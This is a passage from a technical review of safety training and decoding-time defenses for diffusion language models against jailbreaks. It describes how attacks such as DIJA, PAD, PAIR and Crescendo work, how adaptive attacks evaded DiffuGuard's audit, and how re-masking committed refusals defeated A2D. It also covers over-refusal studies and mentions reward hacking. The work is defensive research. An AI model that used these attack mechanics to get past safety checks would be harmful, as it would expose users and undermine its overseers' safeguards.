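| MMaDA, original | 98.0 | 79.3 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| MMaDA, control | 54.3 | 77.6 | 72.0 | 50.7 |
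| MMaDA, RA | 46.3 | 81.7 | 55.3 | 45.7 |

On the two LLaDA models, the contaminated starts clearly helped against PAIR, Crescendo and GCG, but they mattered less than in the anchoring test. On LLaDA, the control's ordinary training accounts for 18.0 of the 34.3 points by which RA lowered PAIR's success rate, and 33.0 of the 46.7 points for GCG. In the anchoring test at step 16, it accounts for only 12.0 of 80.4 points.

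It is a little surprising that RA did better than the control against GCG. This version of the attack is designed to make a harmful response more probable at the first step from blanks, and the control's training adjusts those same first-step probabilities, while RA trains mostly on later states. The control may have gained less because the responses it trained on seldom included the harmful ones it needed to suppress.

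RA is weakest against ReNeLLM. On LLaDA, the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time after RA, only 3.4 points below the control's rate, and RA's results varied by more than that between runs. On MMaDA, ReNeLLM succeeded slightly more often after RA than against the original model. RA also showed no clear improvement against GCG on MMaDA, since the 5-point difference from the control is smaller than the variation between RA's runs.

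The results vary considerably with the judge and the requests. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, RA lowered ReNeLLM's success rate on LLaDA from the control's 68.3% to 45.0%, while phrase matching showed no difference. On AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, ReNeLLM's success rate was 96% for the control and 56% for RA. Crescendo's success rate there fell only from 80% to 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 50 requests, although RA had resisted Crescendo much better on JBB-Behaviors. The results for PAIR were the most consistent, with success rates of 18% for the control and 6% for RA.

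RA training also gave MMaDA no benefit in some of these other tests. On AdvBench, Crescendo succeeded 76% of the time against the control and 78% against the RA model, while GCG succeeded 48% and 50% of the time. Scores from Llama Guard 3 for Crescendo on JBB-Behaviors showed no improvement either, at 64.0% for the original MMaDA and 65.3% for the RA version.

MOSA's rates on LLaDA were close to the control's: 27.3% for PAIR, 77.7% for ReNeLLM, 66.3% for Crescendo and 28.0% for GCG. It did worse on MMaDA, where the model still answered 22.3% of plain requests harmfully.

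A2D also helps against attacks through the prompt. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 77.5% to 12.3% on LLaDA, from 70.6% to 11.3% on LLaDA 1.5 and from 11.0% to 3.8% on Dream. ReNeLLM's success rate fell from 56.5% to 16.7%, from 58.3% to 22.1% and from 41.5% to 9.4% on the same three models, in that order. On LLaDA 1.5, PAIR's success rate stayed low at every response length they tried.

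A2D's advantage over preference training with VRPO is sometimes small. On LLaDA with VRPO, the ReNeLLM attack succeeded 19.2% of the time on HarmBench, 16.3% on JailbreakBench and 13.8% on AdvBench, all within three percentage points of the rates with A2D. On Dream, the PAIR attack succeeded 4.0% of the time with VRPO and 3.8% with A2D. A2D's lead is largest when the response already contains harmful text, which is what it trains models to handle.

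The filling order matters more for these attacks than for DIJA. With A2D on LLaDA, PAIR succeeded 8.8% of the time when the model filled its blanks from right to left, 12.5% when it filled the most confident ones first, and 22.5% from left to right. The right-to-left figure may be low partly because the model gives worse answers to all prompts when it writes backwards. But anyone running an open model can choose the order, so 22.5% is the fairer estimate of how vulnerable the model is.

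### Does the model detect harm again?

Yamabe and Sakuma offer what they call a plausible mechanism for why practice on half-written answers carries over to attacks through the prompt. Whatever the attack, the model must produce harmful words at some step to give a harmful response. It may fail to recognize a disguised request at first, but once its own harmful words appear, it is in the kind of state it practiced on in RA. It then has another chance to detect the harm and return to a safe response.

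The anchoring results show that an RA model can do this when someone else has planted the words and the request is openly harmful. They don't show that this is what happens under PAIR or Crescendo, where the request is disguised as well. The published success rates describe only the finished responses, and there are at least two other ways in which RA could have lowered them:

- The model may recognize more disguised requests at the first step. Training on half-written answers can also change what the model does with a blank one. In practice, RA rewards the model for paying attention to the request when the words in the response point the other way.
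- The model may simply have become more cautious. A model that refuses more of everything would also refuse the softened, harmless requests that PAIR often produces. Llama Guard 3 rated only 4.0% of the control's responses to PAIR harmful in the first place, so much of the improvement that GPT-4o saw may consist of extra refusals of fairly mild requests.

A simple way to check whether a model recovered or refused at the start would be to read its safe responses. Committed words stay in the text, so a model that began to comply and then recovered should leave some compliant words next to its refusal. A response that contains only a refusal suggests that the model refused at the start.

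A more direct test would switch models partway through a response. This is easy because RA is a LoRA correction on top of the original weights. For example, the control could generate the first 16 steps of a response to a PAIR prompt, and the RA model could generate the rest. The attack success rate should be close to RA's 10.0% if later detection explains the benefit, or stay near the control's 26.3% if the benefit comes from the first steps. Running the models in the opposite order would give a second check.

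Wang and colleagues recorded, step by step, when refusal words became the most probable choice and whether the model then committed them, but only for LLaDA and Dream without recovery training. The same measurement on an RA model would show whether refusal words return after the first compliant ones appear.

Jeung and colleagues have somewhat better evidence of late detection for A2D. In their example of a harmful request disguised as a story, the end-of-sequence probability jumps only after the model has written a compliant opening. This matches what Yamabe and Sakuma propose for a different method, but a single example doesn't show how often it happens.

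The failures are consistent with the explanation. ReNeLLM embeds a request in another task, so the answer is disguised in the same way. Yamabe and Sakuma conclude that RA can fail when nothing on the surface of the response looks harmful, in which case later steps reveal nothing new. But a well-disguised request would also escape detection at the first step, so these failures don't favor either explanation.

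The transfer is better established than the reason for it. RECAP had a similar effect in left-to-right models, where training on planted reasoning also made the models safer on disguised requests even when no reasoning was planted.

### Why RA and A2D cannot be ranked

Both teams applied DIJA to LLaDA on JailbreakBench, but neither tested the other's method, so their results may not be directly comparable. DIJA's success rate fell from 92.0% to 35.7% after RA and from 87.5% to 1.3% after A2D.

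But the choice of judge alone can change the first figure by a factor of three, since it is 11.7% with Llama Guard 3. The form of the response also affects the scores. An A2D model mostly leaves its blanks empty, while an RA model writes text around the fixed text, and a judge may score the two differently. Jeung and colleagues' percentages on JailbreakBench are multiples of 1.25, so they apparently used 80 of the 100 requests.

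The tests of attacks through the prompt differ even more. PAIR succeeded far more often against the original LLaDA in Jeung and colleagues' main test than in Yamabe and Sakuma's, so the reductions to 12.3% in one setting and 10.0% in the other don't show which method is better.

On DIJA, the evidence leans toward A2D because its rates are close to zero on every model and request set. Confirming this would require a direct comparison that applies both methods to the same models and uses the same requests, decoding settings and judge. There doesn't seem to be one yet. Ideally, the methods would also use the same training data, although both already draw on BeaverTails.

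### Tests by other researchers

*MaskForge* (2026), a paper on attacking diffusion models, independently tested A2D by retraining it on Dream, with a Qwen3 model as the judge. The defense reduced DIJA's success rate from 79% to 26% and PAD's from 66% to 30%, but A2D's developers, Jeung and colleagues, had reported a fall to 0.0% for DIJA on the same model.

The undefended rates are similar in the two papers, so a weaker version of DIJA can't explain the gap. The retrained copy may have been trained less well than the original, especially since the A2D paper is inconsistent about the amount of training data. The judges may also have treated the fixed text differently. Scoring the original A2D model and the retrained copy with the same judge would help distinguish between these explanations.

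*MaskForge* also found that an attack that adapts its approach to the request still succeeded 85% of the time against the A2D version of Dream. So even for A2D, which has the best published results, resistance to DIJA and PAD doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks that supply partly blank text. *MaskForge* compared A2D with a safety reminder in the prompt and with preference training, but did not test RA.

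A defense can make a model easier to attack. In *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026), Singh found that an attack on committed refusals succeeded 89.9% of the time against a model with A2D training, compared with 76.1% against the undefended model. Singh attributes this to the way A2D refuses, which is to end the response without any words. A worded refusal leaves text in the response that makes further refusal more likely, just as compliant words make compliance more likely. Singh gives the same warning about MOSA.

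The attack changes committed tokens, which stay fixed in nearly all the tests above. They do stay fixed when the operator controls decoding, so the result matters most for open models and for services that let users edit a response while the model is writing it. The result also shows why a defense needs to be compared with the undefended model in every new kind of test, since the problem was not apparent from A2D's near-zero rate against DIJA.

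In Jeung and colleagues' results, ordinary refusal training reduced Dream's harmful answers to plain requests to zero but raised PAIR's success rate against it from 11.0% to 31.9%. Dream began with unusually strong safety training of an unknown kind, and further fine-tuning on simple refusals may have displaced some of it.

RA's refusals consist of words, so if Singh's explanation is correct, this effect should be weaker in RA than in A2D. Nobody seems to have tested that, or to have published an attack designed specifically against RA. All results for RA so far come from its developers.

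## What recovery training costs in ability, over-refusal and compute

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate is useful only if the model can still do its ordinary work. Developers check this with ability benchmarks and with harmless requests that sound harmful. The methods score similarly on most benchmarks but need very different amounts of compute.

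### RA's average score

Yamabe and Sakuma tested their models on eleven benchmarks. After RA, the average score rose from 52.2% to 52.6% for LLaDA, from 52.7% to 52.8% for LLaDA 1.5, and from 33.2% to 35.0% for MMaDA. The table shows the benchmarks on which RA changed either LLaDA model's score by more than a point. The control received the same training, but starting from blank responses.

| % correct | LLaDA, original | Control | RA | LLaDA 1.5, original | Control | RA |
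|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 22.0 | 20.7 | 17.1 | 21.3 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 25.8 | 28.6 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 74.4 | 73.7 | 71.6 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 70.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 | 47.2 | 49.6 | 54.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 27.9 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.0 |

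LLaDA solved 36 of HumanEval's 164 problems before RA and 28 after, a fall of about 5 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The published totals don't show whether the fall could be chance, because that depends on how many individual answers changed. If LLaDA failed eight problems it had previously solved and solved no new ones, the standard error of the difference is only 1.7 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If it failed 20 it had previously solved and solved 12 new ones, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the fall could plausibly be chance.

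Scores on MBPP, which has 500 problems, changed in the opposite direction. Across both programming tests, LLaDA solved 165 problems before RA and 164 after, while LLaDA 1.5 solved 176 before and 178 after. The LLaDA control solved 177, so the contaminated starts may have kept LLaDA from solving a few more problems, as it would have with ordinary reinforcement learning, though LLaDA 1.5 shows no such gap.

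The drop on PIQA is probably real, because the test has about 1,800 questions and both LLaDA models lost several points, while the controls lost less than one. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest forgetting or a change in output style as the cause. RA also trains the model to move away from procedural text when the request is harmful, and some of this avoidance may have carried over to the household tasks in PIQA, where the model must choose which of two procedures would work.

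TruthfulQA scores rose for all three models, and the controls account for a little under half of the rise. Yamabe and Sakuma say the reward model made the models more truthful. That may be right, but a model that had become more inclined to object would also score higher, because many correct answers in TruthfulQA deny something the question assumes.

### Tests in which the model writes nothing

Many benchmarks supply the possible answers. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each one and counts the question as correct if the right answer is the most probable. The model doesn't write anything, so it can't refuse, ramble or stop early.

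Nine of RA's eleven benchmarks, all except HumanEval and MBPP, probably worked this way. Yamabe and Sakuma followed the settings of Nie and colleagues and reported a score of 53.3% for the original LLaDA on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Fine-tuned versions of LLaDA scored between 83% and 85% on the same test when Jeung and colleagues had them write out their answers. So the stable average mostly shows that RA left the model's knowledge intact, and it provides little evidence about the model's writing.

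For A2D, this kind of scoring can miss the most likely side effect, which is end-of-sequence tokens appearing in harmless answers. Suppose training gave every blank in a harmless answer a 50% chance of holding that token, halving the probability of every other token. Two three-token candidate answers would each become one-eighth as probable, so the same one would still rank higher. The benchmark score would not change, but users would get half-empty replies.

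Jeung and colleagues avoided part of this problem. On the LLaDA models, they scored supplied answers for four of their ten benchmarks and had the model write its own answers for the other six. But they limited the written answers to three tokens for MMLU and 64 for the rest. On GSM8K, where a model usually writes out its working, LLaDA with A2D scored 51.1%. Wen and colleagues measured 78.5% for the original LLaDA, and the short limit probably explains most of that gap.

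### A2D and template-refusal training

The table gives the average scores in percent for A2D and the three other fine-tuning methods that Jeung and colleagues tried.

| | Original | Refusal training | Safe answers | VRPO | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, general | 66.6 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 66.2 |
| LLaDA, mathematics and science | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.1 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| LLaDA, coding | 32.6 | 29.8 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
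| LLaDA 1.5, general | 66.4 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| LLaDA 1.5, mathematics and science | 46.9 | 40.4 | 36.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 |
| LLaDA 1.5, coding | 32.0 | 29.3 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 35.6 |
| Dream, general | 63.0 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
| Dream, mathematics and science | 57.2 | 46.9 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Dream, coding | 57.4 | 54.3 | 51.0 | 56.4 | 57.4 |

A2D slightly lowered the mathematics and science average, which combines GSM8K and GPQA, by 0.8 to 2.1 points on all three models. Fine-tuning on safe answers caused a much larger drop, even though it doesn't teach the model to refuse anything. Some of the loss that people attribute to safety training may therefore come from fine-tuning on conversational answers that contain no mathematics.

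The LLaDA models' coding scores rose by 2.4 and 3.6 points with A2D. They also rose after fine-tuning on safe answers, so learning to stop harmful answers may not be the cause.

Template-refusal training reduced ability more clearly. In Wen and colleagues' tests of LLaDA, the average score on seven benchmarks fell from 47.7% to 45.9%. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by a point or less, while the other five fell. GPQA dropped from 32.4% to 27.5%, losing about two thirds of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing, although the result is noisy because GPQA has only a few hundred questions. The drop from 51.5% to 47.8% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, is more reliable because BBH has over 6,000 questions.

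Wen and colleagues expected some loss because their training included no ordinary data to preserve the model's abilities, and they think the loss could be reduced. A2D's results support this, since its training included harmless examples and led to a smaller loss. But the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of those examples.

### Refusing harmless requests

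Over-refusal needs its own tests, such as XSTest and OR-Bench. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes both as sets of requests that contain risky-sounding language but are harmless in context. One XSTest example is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

When Yamabe and Sakuma trained RA only on harmful pairs, the models refused too many harmless requests, so they added the harmless pairs in BeaverTails. In those pairs, the visible words come from a harmless answer, and a reward model that values helpfulness should score a refusal poorly. They report no over-refusal benchmark, so it is unclear how much over-refusal remained. This is the largest gap in the evidence on RA's costs. It also makes the safety results harder to interpret, because extra caution could explain part of RA's success against attacks through the prompt.

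Jeung and colleagues report that models trained with A2D refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest, while ordinary refusal training and VRPO raised refusal rates. The A2D result is surprisingly good, because *The Tokens Strike Back* reports that the unmodified LLaDA Instruct refuses 20.7% of these requests, as judged by the WildGuard classifier. Either A2D removed refusals the model already had, or the two papers count refusals differently.

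The zero is also hard to reconcile with the early-stopping rule, which at a threshold of 0.9 stopped four of the 250 XSTest requests on LLaDA 1.5. Even without the rule, the model would probably have returned nothing for those four. A check for refusal phrases would count an empty reply as compliance, which may have happened here.

The second test used the 70 longest harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The table shows the percentage that each model answered.

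| | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| Refusal training | 25.7 | 28.6 | 4.3 |
| VRPO | 44.3 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| A2D | 47.1 | 54.3 | 12.9 |

The A2D version answered six fewer prompts than the original on LLaDA, six more on LLaDA 1.5 and one fewer on Dream. With 70 prompts, a score near 50% has a standard error of 6 points, so neither the fall on LLaDA nor the rise on LLaDA 1.5 is strong evidence by itself. Across all three models, the originals answered 81 of 210 prompts and the A2D versions answered 80, which is decent evidence that A2D doesn't add much over-refusal on average.

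Dream with A2D declined about seven of every eight harmless prompts. The original Dream would also have declined nearly all of those, so A2D added few refusals, but that isn't evidence that the finished models are easy to use. The same model got a perfect score on XSTest, so a perfect score there doesn't carry over to longer and harder prompts like these.

### Why refusal training spills over

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues trace over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests, which they call refusal triggers. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model learns to associate these phrases with refusing too.

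Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests so that only the harmless content remained. For example, a request about breaking into an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents from it legally. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 with a version of Qi and colleagues' training on harmful openings, so the result applies directly to recovery training. The model refused 22.2% of the rewritten requests before training and 94.7% after training on harmful requests alone. When they loosened the wording until the requests had little in common with the originals, the refusal rate after training fell to 61.9%.

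Harmless training data should counteract this, but its content matters more than its quantity. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 examples built from the refusal triggers. The table shows the results for Llama 2 trained on harmful openings.

| | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger-based data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, Koala (everyday requests), % | 7.8 | 33.3 | 12.2 |
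| Refused, harmless half of JailbreakBench, % | 56.0 | 92.0 | 39.0 |
| Refused, GSM8K, % | 0.2 | 51.2 | 1.0 |
| Refused, hard prompts from OR-Bench, % | 4.9 | 99.9 | 55.3 |
| Prefilling attack success on HEx-PHI, % | 62.4 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

When trained with Alpaca data, the model refused half of the maths problems in GSM8K. The trigger-based data nearly eliminated those refusals with little loss of safety, but the model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts. These rates come from phrase matching, so individual figures may be inaccurate, but such errors can't explain differences this large.

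Reinforcement learning on an uncensored version of Llama 3, using a rule-based reward and Alpaca, caused no refusals on GSM8K but raised refusals of the hard OR-Bench prompts from 16.8% to 98.5%. RA also uses reinforcement learning. If it behaves similarly, its ability scores could stay level while the model refuses many more requests that merely sound dangerous.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) explains the spillover through gradients. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss for refusing a harmful request, and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss for refusing a harmless one that resembles it. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful request changes the second loss by about

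$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b.$$

If the gradient for refusing a harmful request is similar to the gradient for refusing a harmless one, training on the first lowers the loss on the second, and the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless request even without training on it. The paper finds that the gradient from training on harmful requests is more similar to the gradient for refusing harmless look-alikes than to the gradient for answering them. Its remedy removes the shared refusal direction from the look-alikes' gradients and trains the network to represent harmful requests and their look-alikes more differently.

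Both papers study left-to-right models, but neither explanation depends on the writing order, so both should apply to diffusion models. They would also explain some of the differences between the methods:

- A2D takes its harmless examples from BeaverTails, the same source as its harmful ones. Its 1,288 retained examples should therefore cover many of the same triggers.
- The ordinary refusal training in Jeung and colleagues' comparison used only harmful requests. Its poor compliance on OR-Bench may reflect the missing harmless data more than the choice of a worded refusal as the target.
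- Template-refusal training had no harmless examples either, which adds to the concern that it makes models refuse harmless templates.

Recovery training may also create triggers within the response, because the harmful answers it uses contain plenty of ordinary words.

### Training time

RA takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate the responses it trains on. Yamabe and Sakuma used four H100 GPUs, and training took 15.7 hours for LLaDA, 16.8 for LLaDA 1.5 and 15.6 for MMaDA. Each model therefore needed 62 to 67 GPU-hours, and each of the 2,500 updates took roughly 23 seconds. If each of the eight pairs in a batch gets six responses, an update that starts from blanks involves 48 responses, and the network has to process each one 128 times before scoring can begin.

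A later intervention step reduces the compute needed for each update because fewer denoising steps remain. Starting at step 64 of 128 halves the number of steps needed to generate each response. When the intervention step rises linearly from 0 to $t_{\max}$, the average number of steps per response is $T - t_{\max}/2$, where $T$ is the total number of denoising steps. With 128 total steps, a maximum of 32 therefore saves about 12% of the steps, and a maximum of 96 saves about 37%. These savings are limited because a maximum that is too large leads to reward hacking.

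Supervised methods don't have the model write responses during training. Jeung and colleagues estimate that one A2D update on a single 320-token example takes 9.7 trillion operations, the same as ordinary fine-tuning, because A2D only changes the target tokens. They don't report training times, but ten passes through 3,021 examples would take about 290,000 trillion operations, or roughly 16 minutes on one H100 at a realistic 300 trillion operations per second. If the training set had 30,000 examples, the figure given in the paper's main text, training would take under three hours. On these estimates, RA would need somewhere between 20 and 250 times as many GPU-hours.

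VRPO takes 29.0 trillion operations per example, three times as many as A2D. It trains on two responses instead of one and also runs both through a frozen copy of the model. The estimate seems to be based on one random masking per response, but VRPO normally averages over several, so the true figure is probably higher.

Even RA's 16 hours are modest compared with training a model from scratch, and developers do this training only once. Neither RA nor A2D adds steps when the finished model answers a user.

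### Costs that nobody has measured

The most obvious gap in the evidence is long answers. RA trained on responses of 128 tokens, and most of A2D's tests on the LLaDA models allowed 64. A small tendency to stop too early would hardly show up at those lengths. If a model had a 0.1% chance of wrongly ending a harmless answer at each token, it would cut short about 6% of 64-token answers but 63% of 1,000-token ones. Dream's score didn't fall on coding tests that allowed up to 1,024 tokens, which is somewhat reassuring, although most of those programs are short.

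Harmless text that quotes harmful material could be a harder case. A content moderator may ask for a summary of a threatening message, a historian for a translation of a propaganda leaflet, and a novelist for a villain's speech. The correct response to each contains words that recovery training has taught the model to steer away from. A2D might stop halfway through, and RA might turn the quotation into a refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench wouldn't reliably detect these failures because they focus on harmful-sounding requests rather than harmful-sounding answers.

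An unnecessary refusal may also be worse for the user with A2D than with RA. A user who gets an empty or truncated reply instead of "I can't help with that" may not realize that the model refused, and so may not know to rephrase the request. The published refusal rates count both kinds of reply as the same failure.

MMaDA also interprets and generates images, but Yamabe and Sakuma trained and tested it only on text. The same network handles both, so RA could have made the model better or worse at working with images.

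## Correcting harmful tokens during decoding

Recovery training changes how a model fills its blanks, but standard decoding keeps committed tokens until the end, so even a perfectly trained model can only fill the blanks around them. Several newer methods change the decoding procedure instead of the model's weights, and some can turn committed tokens back into blanks.

### What 32 fixed tokens leave room for

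The anchoring test at step 32 fixes 32 randomly placed words of a harmful answer in a response of 128 positions. These words divide the other 96 positions into 33 gaps that average 2.9 blanks in length.

One safe way to finish is to use the fixed words in harmless sentences. In the earlier stand-in, where opening a certain blue box counts as harmful, suppose that "Turn", "then" and "lid" are fixed with three blanks between each pair. The model could write "Turn away from it then and leave the lid shut". Doing this with 32 fixed words instead of three, in a text that still makes sense, is much harder.

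The model could also put a short refusal in one of the gaps. A refusal of eight tokens fits at the start of the response only 9% of the time, but on average about three of the gaps are long enough for it. The user would then see a refusal among fragments of a harmful answer. The fragments alone are rarely much use, so most of the danger comes from what the model adds between them. If the answer depends on four particular words, the chance that all four are among the 32 tokens is about 1 in 300.

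A2D has the simplest solution, which is to fill every blank with an end-of-sequence token. If the software cuts the reply at the first of these tokens, the user sees a third of a word on average. The user sees this little only when the fixed words are scattered. If they are the first 32 words of the response, the user sees all of them unless something deletes them.

### Choosing safer tokens before committing them

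A decoder can intervene while a position is still blank. DiffuGuard, the defense of Li and colleagues, does this by adding randomness to the choice of which predictions to keep. The usual rule keeps the most confident ones. DiffuGuard ranks each candidate $i$ at step $n$ of $N$ by

$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence and $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For LLaDA, $\alpha_0$ is 0.3. Suppose a compliant word has a confidence of 0.9, a refusal word elsewhere has 0.7, and the decoder can keep only one of them. The usual rule always keeps the compliant word. At the first step, DiffuGuard keeps the refusal word about 14% of the time. By the halfway point, the random term is too small to change the result.

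On its own, this modestly lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised requests against LLaDA, from 24.0% to 21.0%. It also lowered the GSM8K score from 74.7% to 71.7%.

Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, by Wang and colleagues, is more selective. It builds on their finding that refusal words often become likely for a few steps and then lose out before the model commits them. During the first eight steps, the decoder checks each blank among the first eight positions for three conditions:

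- The combined probability of refusal words is above a low threshold (0.6% for LLaDA).
- It exceeds the combined probability of compliance words such as "Sure" by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most probable tokens.

If all three conditions hold for three steps in a row, the decoder commits the most probable refusal word there, at most twice per response. The method needs no extra passes through the network because it uses probabilities the model has already computed. On HarmBench, it reduced DIJA's success rate from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream, and GSM8K scores fell by less than 0.3 points. PAIR's success rate against LLaDA fell from 48% to 36%.

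Committing to "sorry" early doesn't guarantee a safe response, however. When Wang and colleagues fixed a compliant phrase in the middle of a response, LLaDA sometimes opened with a complete refusal but gave harmful instructions after the fixed phrase. Early commitment adds refusal words near the start but doesn't change a compliant phrase later in the response.

*The Tokens Strike Back* changes the predictions themselves. Its method, SADDER, uses a collection of unsafe texts to estimate what an unsafe response would have at each position. It then moves the model's probabilities away from that estimate:

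$$\tilde p_i(v) = p_i(v) + w\,a_i\,\big[p_i(v) - p_i^{\text{unsafe}}(v)\big].$$

Here $w$ is the strength of the correction. The switch $a_i$ is 1 if the network's internal state at position $i$ is closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $w$ is 0.5. If a word has a probability of 0.6 under the model and 0.9 based on the unsafe texts, its probability drops to 0.45. A word with a probability of 0.1 under the model that never appears in the unsafe texts rises to 0.15.

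In LLaDA and Dream, the standard version of SADDER affects only blanks, and it did little against DIJA. DIJA's success rate went from 78.7% to 79.0% on LLaDA and from 82.0% to 77.7% on Dream. A variant that corrects every blank during the first steps reduced PAD's success rate on Dream from 51.7% to 42.7%. It also lowered Dream's refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest from 55.5% to 17.9%, but raised the rate of harmful replies to the test's unsafe requests from 0% to 6.9%.

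These results fit the limit on fixed tokens. DIJA's template is in place from the first step, and a small change to the predictions around it does not change the template, which has the strongest influence.

### Turning committed tokens back into blanks

The second part of DiffuGuard can remove text. It assumes that the operator can separate the user's original request from the template an attacker has added. The software runs the request alone through the network and averages the internal states. It then compares this average with the one for the full input at the first step, using the cosine distance between the two. If the distance is above 0.1, the software repairs the first block of the response once it is complete:

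1. It turns a random 90% of the block's tokens back into blanks.
2. It bans each removed token from returning to the same position.
3. The model fills the blanks again in eight extra steps.

The audit measures how much the template changes the way the model processes the request. It doesn't check the model's output, so it can't detect a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt. That would explain why the repair made no difference on WildJailbreak, although it accounted for nearly all of DiffuGuard's effect on PAD and DIJA.

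In the LLaDA tests, one block covered the entire response of 128 positions, so a 90% repair leaves about 13 tokens of the old answer in place. The model then faces much the same task as in an anchoring test. The success rate of PAD against LLaDA changes accordingly:

| Share of tokens removed, % | 75 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens left, out of 128 | 32 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| PAD success rate, % | 88.1 | 79.2 | 59.6 | 30.8 |

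This resembles the original LLaDA's anchoring results, which also rose steeply with the number of harmful tokens. So removing most of a harmful answer isn't enough if the model recovers badly from what remains.

In Li and colleagues' main result, DiffuGuard combined with a safety reminder in the system prompt lowered the average success rate of six attacks across four models from 47.9% to 14.7%. DiffuGuard alone lowered it to 27.8%, and the reminder alone to about 33%. The two complement each other, since the reminder helped a good deal against disguised requests but hardly at all against DIJA.

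The defense was less effective against attackers who knew about it. When a second model rewrote the attack to keep the measured distance low, PAD's success rate rose from 24.4% to 65.6% against LLaDA and from 37.3% to 84.6% against Dream. These figures appear to have been measured with the safety reminder in place.

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* both steers the blanks and removes text. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the network's internal states at the blank positions. The vector is the average difference between the states for refusals and for compliant answers to the same requests. Its strength varies from step to step:

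$$g_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{s_t - \tau}{\delta},\, 0,\, 1\right),$$

where $s_t$ measures how strongly the committed text resembles a harmful context. The decoder doesn't steer at all while $s_t$ is below the threshold $\tau$, and it steers at full strength once $s_t$ reaches $\tau + \delta$.

Once the model has filled the first 32 positions, a small classifier checks the network's internal states at those positions for signs of harm. If it detects harm, the software blanks the entire block and 80% of the prompt, and the model rewrites the block under steering. On LLaDA, this lowered the success rate of the DIJA attack from 85.5% to 63.4% and of an adversarial prefix from 32.7% to 0.7%. On Dream, the average success rate over three attacks barely changed, from 18.5% to 17.3%. The method used 19.5% more computation than ordinary decoding. Running the classifier after every block raised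 this to 39.4% and improved safety only modestly.

Hiding most of the prompt is drastic, but it accounts for much of the protection. Without this step, DIJA's success rate on LLaDA was 82.0%. Removing the whole prompt instead of 60% of it was more effective and raised refusals on XSTest only from 13.2% to 17.0%. But a model that can't see the question may give an irrelevant answer instead of refusing, and a count of refusals would miss that.

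The table compares the four methods on DIJA, using each paper's own test of LLaDA.

| Method | Removes committed tokens | DIJA success rate, % | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuGuard, without the reminder | Yes | 98.7 → 51.9 | One pass for the audit, eight steps for a repair |
| Refusal-Aware Early Commitment | No | 40.5 → 34.0 | Almost none |
| Adaptive steering and remasking | Yes | 85.5 → 63.4 | 19.5% |
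| SADDER | No | 78.7 → 79.0 | No extra passes |

These reductions are all proportionally smaller than those in the developers' own tests of RA (92.0% to 35.7%) and A2D (87.5% to 1.3%). However, those tests used different requests and judges, and the low starting rate for early commitment suggests that the attack may not have worked as intended in that test.

### DiffuGuard in other researchers' tests

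*The Tokens Strike Back* reran DiffuGuard against DIJA with two judges. On Dream, the attack's success rate fell from 82.0% to 33.3% according to the HarmBench classifier, but the share of responses Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe rose from 80.7% to 84.0%. The text also became nearly unreadable. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 11 to 537. Many responses were probably too garbled to work as instructions but still contained dangerous phrases. An earlier version of the steering-and-remasking method showed the same pattern, but milder.

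The rerun also tested a version of the repair that could change only the positions that were blank at the start. With this restriction, the HarmBench classifier rated 69.3% of Dream's responses harmful. The two versions used different audit thresholds, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from overwriting the attacker's text.

That is awkward for a service that lets people fill gaps in their own documents, because someone completing a form letter expects the existing text to stay as it is. An operator could refuse whenever the audit finds a problem, but would then need an audit with few false alarms.

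### Models that revise their own text

Some newer diffusion models are designed to correct mistakes by revising committed tokens. As Yao describes it, LLaDA2.1 rescores its visible tokens after each step and replaces a token if the network now assigns a different one a probability above 0.5. RemeDi, a 9-billion-parameter model, ranks all positions by confidence at every step and blanks those below a cutoff.

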